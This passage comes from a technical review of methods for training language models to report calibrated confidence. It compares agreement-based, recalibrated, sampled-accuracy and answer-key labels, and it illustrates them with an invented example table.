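Discrimination improved in all six cases, though only slightly in some. Calibration improved on medicine and law but got worse on TruthfulQA for both models. One likely reason is that the models had learnt to state too little confidence for this set. They answered about 80% of its questions correctly, far more than in most of their training data. Its questions have only two options, so even a guess is right half the time, whereas on MMLU-Pro an answer shared by eight of ten samples might be right only 35% of the time.

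The last column shows the effect of a second training task, in which the model sees two questions and picks the one it is more confident of answering correctly. The label is the question whose sampled answers agree more, so these examples need no answer key. Training on comparisons alone didn't improve the stated confidence numbers. Adding them to the recalibrated examples lowered the average error on the new subjects for both models.

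Training on a single dataset transferred less reliably. GPT-4.1-mini trained only on MMLU-Pro had an ECE of 0.04 on trivia, as low as that of any model trained on trivia. When trained only on trivia, it had an ECE of 0.38 on GSM8K, and its accuracy there fell from 21% to 6%. Agreement was much more reliable on trivia than on arithmetic, so the trivia labels probably taught the model to be too confident elsewhere.

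Sampled accuracy doesn't solve the problem of transfer. Wang and colleagues trained a model only on mathematics questions, with labels that combine sampled accuracy and the correctness of each response. On eight datasets of other kinds, average ECE fell from 0.469 to 0.255, but AUROC also fell, from 0.657 to 0.612. The model became less overconfident overall without getting better at recognizing its errors.

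Trainers who have known answers in the new subject can correct the finished model's stated confidence without retraining it. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) did this by using isotonic regression on 1,000 questions to map each stated confidence to the accuracy observed at that level. A program then has to replace the number in the model's output, and trainers need to refit the regression if users start asking different kinds of questions.

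### Using the answer key directly

Trainers who have a reference answer for every training question can replace agreement with sampled accuracy, the share of the model's sampled answers that are correct. This is the natural label when the model states its confidence before it answers, because it has not yet chosen an answer to judge. *Position* (2026) describes a training goal in which the model estimates its chance of answering a question correctly, and a scoring rule that rewards honest probabilities compares that estimate with its sampled accuracy.

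When the model states its confidence after an answer, Wang and colleagues' label is more suitable because it is 50 points higher for right answers to a question than for wrong ones. The label is the average of the model's sampled accuracy on the question, estimated from 50 samples, and the correctness of the response itself. Averaged over those samples, the label still equals the sampled accuracy.

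The table shows each kind of label for the invented samples about Henry I and the closest planet. The recalibrated labels come from the invented curve above, plus the assumption that answers with 20% agreement are right 5% of the time.

| Answer | Raw agreement | Recalibrated agreement | Sampled accuracy | Wang and colleagues' label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yorkshire (right) | 70% | 55% | 70% | 85% |
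| Normandy (wrong) | 20% | 5% | 70% | 35% |
| Venus (wrong) | 90% | 65% | 0% | 0% |

Only the last two columns mark Venus as an error. Catching such errors is the main advantage of using the answer key directly, since recalibration cannot separate one repeated error from the right answers around it. The advantage carries over to new questions only if the model can detect such errors from its own internal state. In experiments by Tan and colleagues, classifiers trained on known answers could partly detect them. But in the comparison by Xi and colleagues, models trained on sampled accuracy were no better overall than models trained on raw agreement.

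*ConfTuner* does without repeated samples. Its training penalty is the squared error of each possible confidence value, weighted by the probability $p(c)$ that the model would write it. With $z$ equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the penalty is

$$\sum_c p(c)\,(c - z)^2.$$

If answers of a certain kind are right two-thirds of the time, the average penalty is lowest when the model always writes 67% after them. The model learns this figure from whether each of many answers was right, much as isotonic regression does, but it can group answers by anything it detects in the question or the answer, not just by agreement.

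Direct labels are more sensitive than recalibrated agreement to mistakes in the answer key. If the reference answer to one question is wrong and the model always gives the true answer, the sampled accuracy for that question is 0% instead of 100%. In a group of 100 questions with unanimous answers, the same mistake lowers the recalibrated label by one percentage point. Recalibrated agreement is therefore safer when the key is unreliable, as well as when it is small. Direct labels are better when the key is large and accurate.
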